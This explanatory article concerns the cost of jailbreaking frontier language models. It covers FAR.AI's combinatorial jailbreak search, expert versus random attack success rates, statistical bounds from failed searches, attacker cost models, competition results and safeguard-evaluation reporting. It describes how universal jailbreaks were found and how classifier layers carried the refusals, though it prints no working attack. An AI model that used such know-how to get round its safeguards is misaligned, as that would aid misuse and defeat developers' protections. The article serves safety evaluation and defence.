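| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | None found | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | None found | 0 |

Timm and colleagues say the expert found roughly ten times as many jailbreaks as random search. The expert also tried fewer combinations, so the difference in success rate is larger. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, and on Gemini, 46% were, compared with 1.8%. Both drew on the same 67 techniques, so the expert's advantage came from knowing which to use.

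That knowledge was worth little money on these two models, because an attacker with the same software could find a jailbreak without it for less than $300. It would be worth much more on models that random search can't break, but the expert didn't break those either.

The expert also doesn't seem to have found different kinds of weakness than random search did. Across the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain, the expert's success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 with those of random search. A developer can therefore use a cheap random search to learn roughly where a model is weak.

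Random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models. When FAR.AI sent plain biology requests to Grok and Gemini, the services blocked 81% to 100% of them before the model produced any text. They blocked no plain cybersecurity requests this way, and both models had universal jailbreaks in that domain. This suggests that separate filters protected the two models in biology, though FAR.AI didn't test the models with the filters off.

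### What the test leaves out

The results show that combined attacks can succeed, but we can't tell whether, or by how much, combining the techniques helped, because FAR.AI doesn't report how the 23 core strategies performed alone.

The test does have a control without any technique, in which the team sent each of the 360 plain requests ten times. Grok gave harmful help at least once on 15 requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Fable on none. Repeating plain requests therefore can't explain the jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini, but a single strong core strategy might explain them.

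Timm and colleagues also compared random combinations that contained a given technique with those that didn't. The five techniques that the expert favoured most all raised the success rate, while five that the expert left out had little effect or lowered it. But this comparison averages over the other techniques in each combination, so it can't show whether two techniques depend on each other. Testing every core strategy alone on all 360 requests would take 8,280 queries per model, about a seventh of the number used in the first stage.

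The team also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because a separate search for each of the many combinations and requests would have cost too much. They write that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, where fixed attacks tend to stall. The exclusion therefore matters most for Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with no recorded jailbreaks. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible one.

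FAR.AI's search failed, but a different one has since found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. FAR.AI's count of zero was still correct for the combinations it tried.

### What 1,000 failures prove

Suppose each random combination has a chance $p$ of being a universal jailbreak. After $n$ failed draws, the same 95% limit applies to $p$ as to the success rate of single attempts:

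$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 failures, $p_{\max}$ is about 0.3%. If each draw costs $c$, an attacker who draws in the same way should expect to spend at least

$$\frac{c}{p_{\max}}\approx\frac{cn}{3}.$$

At $1 a draw, that is about $330. The tester spent $cn$, so a search that finds nothing can only support a minimum expected cost of about a third of that amount. To show that random search would cost attackers at least $1 million on average, a developer would have to spend about $3 million on draws that all fail.

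An individual attacker may pay much less than the average. If 0.3% of combinations work, an attacker has a 14% chance of finding a working one in the first 50 draws. The true share could also be zero, and then no budget would be enough.

A 0.3% share of 100 million combinations is 300,000. So if FAR.AI was equally likely to draw each combination, its 1,000 failures on Fable are compatible with hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks among the combinations it could have tried.

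The limit also applies only to combinations drawn the same way. On Gemini, random search found 18 jailbreaks in 1,000 draws, which gives an upper limit of about 2.8% on the share of random combinations that work. When the expert chose combinations from the same techniques, 46% succeeded. The expert's 500 failures on Fable give a separate limit of about 0.6% for combinations chosen that way. Neither limit covers an adaptive search.

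### FAR.AI's cost model

The $58 and $278 in the results are averages, which FAR.AI calculated by dividing its spending on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one, so the team also estimated the cost of testing combinations one at a time and stopping at the first reliable one.

This attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. Any that remain get a longer test of 103 attempts. That number gives the attacker only a 5% chance of accepting a combination that works on exactly 75% of requests, and an 80% chance of accepting one that works on 85%. In simplified notation, the expected cost is

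$$c\,\bigl[8+s(103-8)\bigr]\times\frac{V}{W}\times D.$$

Here $c$ is now the price of a single attempt, $s$ is the average chance of passing the short test, $V$ is the number of combinations and $W$ is the number expected to pass both tests. The last factor, $D$, is at least 1 and raises the cost if the successful combinations are near-duplicates.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations pass the short test, 20 out of 1,000 pass both the short and long tests, and none are duplicates. Testing a combination takes an average of 17.5 attempts, or about 88 cents, and the attacker tests about 50 combinations to find one that passes both, which costs $44. Giving every combination the long test would cost $258.

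FAR.AI's estimates for this attacker range from $102 to $206 across four domains on Grok, and from $307 to $581 on Gemini. Without the short test, the estimates are five to eleven times higher.

The two ways of calculating cost can give different answers about where a model is weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), names cybersecurity as Grok's weakest domain, with an average cost of $24 per jailbreak. But for an attacker who stops at the first reliable jailbreak, the estimated cost in cybersecurity is $206, the highest of the four domains.

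The correction for duplicates may be part of the reason, and it is hard to justify for this attacker. If ten of 1,000 combinations work, an attacker who picks at random finds the first just as quickly whether the ten are alike or different. Duplicates matter more to the developer, who may be able to stop all ten with one fix if they are alike.

The estimate for models with no universal jailbreaks looks less reliable. FAR.AI is 95% confident that finding one, if any exists, would cost at least $14,200. It gives the same minimum for biology on Gemini, where random search also found nothing. But FAR.AI spent only about $5,000 on Gemini's random search (18 jailbreaks at $278 each), or roughly $1,000 per domain. By the calculation above, 1,000 failures for that total support a minimum expected cost of about $330.

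FAR.AI calculates the same minimum cost whether or not the attacker uses the short test, even though that test made attacks much cheaper wherever jailbreaks existed. The calculation therefore seems to include the cost of the long test for nearly every combination. An attacker who dropped failing combinations after eight attempts would spend far less.

This weakens the headline claim that the cost of breaking the models varied by more than a hundredfold. The draws alone support a smaller difference. Universal jailbreaks made up 6.3% of random combinations on Grok and probably no more than 0.3% on Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they were at least about 21 times rarer on those two models. The cost ratio could still exceed 100 if each attempt on the stronger models costs several times as much as one on Grok. The ranking of the models isn't in doubt, since it stayed the same under every setting the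 team tried.

All these prices cover fees for using the target model, but not the work of collecting the techniques and writing the software, or the cost of replacing banned accounts. FAR.AI presents them as a way to compare models rather than as an estimate of what an attacker without its software would pay.

### Later models, different measures

Newer models have since come out, and other testers have published results for them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds:

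| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts, because getting one harmful answer is much easier than finding a method that works on most requests in a domain. They also don't show coverage at larger budgets, so they can't be used to calculate a cost.

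Gray Swan also runs public competitions. In one held in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% on the hardest model to 11.4% on the easiest. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded, so a developer who had hired just one participant would probably have seen no successful attacks.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It includes a test of refusals under common attack techniques. The index is useful for choosing a model, but it doesn't measure how much an attacker would have to spend to break the model's safeguards.

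### From effort to risk

A developer also needs to know whether the cost of breaking a safeguard would deter attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a way to estimate this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote this example with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT.

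In the proposal, red teamers first estimate how much time the safeguards would add to a harmful task. The developer combines this with an estimate of how long different attackers would keep trying, then compares the resulting risk with the risk that would exist without the model.

For example, suppose 100 people want to carry out the same harmful task:

| Situation | Time needed | People willing to spend that long |
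|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 300 hours | 5 |
| Model without safeguards | 100 hours | 20 |
| Model with safeguards | 160 hours | 12 |

Releasing the model without safeguards adds 15 capable attackers, and releasing it with safeguards adds seven. But if someone publishes a program that gets past the safeguards in two hours, the total time falls to 102 hours and nearly all of the 20 people would go ahead. A developer who had measured the effort only with attackers working separately might still be relying on the 160-hour estimate.

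AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* therefore recommends that developers keep updating the estimate after release, for example through continuous testing or a bounty programme. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the developer can improve the safeguards or change how it offers the model.

Discovering a jailbreak can take much longer than reusing one. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, measured both kinds of effort when they attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download. Developing two new attacks took about 45 minutes for one and about 150 for the other. Reusing a public jailbreak made for an earlier model took about 15 minutes, not counting the original author's work. All three attacks succeeded on at least 99.6% of requests.

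A cheap jailbreak may not be dangerous, because the model's answers may be wrong. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much ability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. This rating describes a jailbreak that someone has already found, so it complements an estimate of what finding one costs.

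### What a test should report

Readers can judge a claim about cost only if they know which attacker it describes. Published studies already give most of the necessary details, though seldom all together:

| What to report | Published example |
|---|---|
| Components and how they can combine | Timm and colleagues sort their 67 techniques by role and allow one transformation per attack |
| Access | Struppek and colleagues state which parts of the model's input each attack has to control |
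| Feedback | OpenAI states that its outside red teamers learned which layer had blocked an attempt |
| Budget | Timm and colleagues give the number of combinations and the cost per jailbreak |
| Coverage at several budgets | The Best-of-N study gives results for up to 10,000 attempts per request |
| Results with each component removed | The TurboFuzzLLM study removes one upgrade at a time |
| Human effort | Struppek and colleagues give the minutes spent on each attack |

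The list should also include the judge's measured error rates. FAR.AI reported these for its July test, but did not report coverage at larger budgets, results for the core strategies alone or an estimate of the expert's working time. That estimate would let readers compare the full cost of expert and random search.

Official guidance covers part of this list. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

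1. State what the safeguards must prevent, preferably including which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. Describe the planned safeguards.
3. Collect evidence that they work, with outside organisations either gathering or reviewing it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

The first step requires developers to say something about the attacker's resources, but the steps let each developer decide how strong that attacker should be. Two developers could therefore follow the steps and produce results that can't be compared. Reporting the details in the table would at least show how the attackers differed.

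AISI gives fewer details about its own tests. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* says that AISI keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results, and publishes only some of its findings. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that AISI's red team had found universal jailbreaks in every frontier model it tested, although finding them was becoming much harder. This is strong evidence that the safeguards could be broken, but outsiders would need to know the team's budgets and access to judge how much harder it has become.

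Some secrecy is reasonable because a full description of an attack would help people repeat it. But a tester can publish the number of queries, the hours of work and what access the attacker had without revealing a working jailbreak. FAR.AI removed sensitive details from its public paper and offers the complete version to governments, developers and established security researchers.

In 2026, developers have moved closer to this kind of reporting in their own tests. OpenAI's documents for GPT-6 Astra cover access, repeated attempts and part of the computing budget. The company has also let outsiders test its safeguards with some layers switched off.

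SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why that helps. SecureBio, which studies biological risks from AI, tested the model both with all its production safeguards on and with the separate biology classifiers switched off. In one set of requests, the testers asked for help evading the screening meant to stop people obtaining dangerous biological material. With all the safeguards on, every version refused these requests. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused them, so nearly all of that version's refusals had depended on the classifiers.

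A test of the complete system would have missed this weakness, and an attacker who got past the classifiers would have met almost no further resistance. SecureBio reported it to OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request in the set even without the classifiers.

The date of a test also matters because developers can change a model's safeguards after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of the same 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Most results stayed steady between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. An estimate of what it costs to break a safeguard can go out of date just as quickly, so testers need to repeat it when the model, its filters or the available attack tools change.
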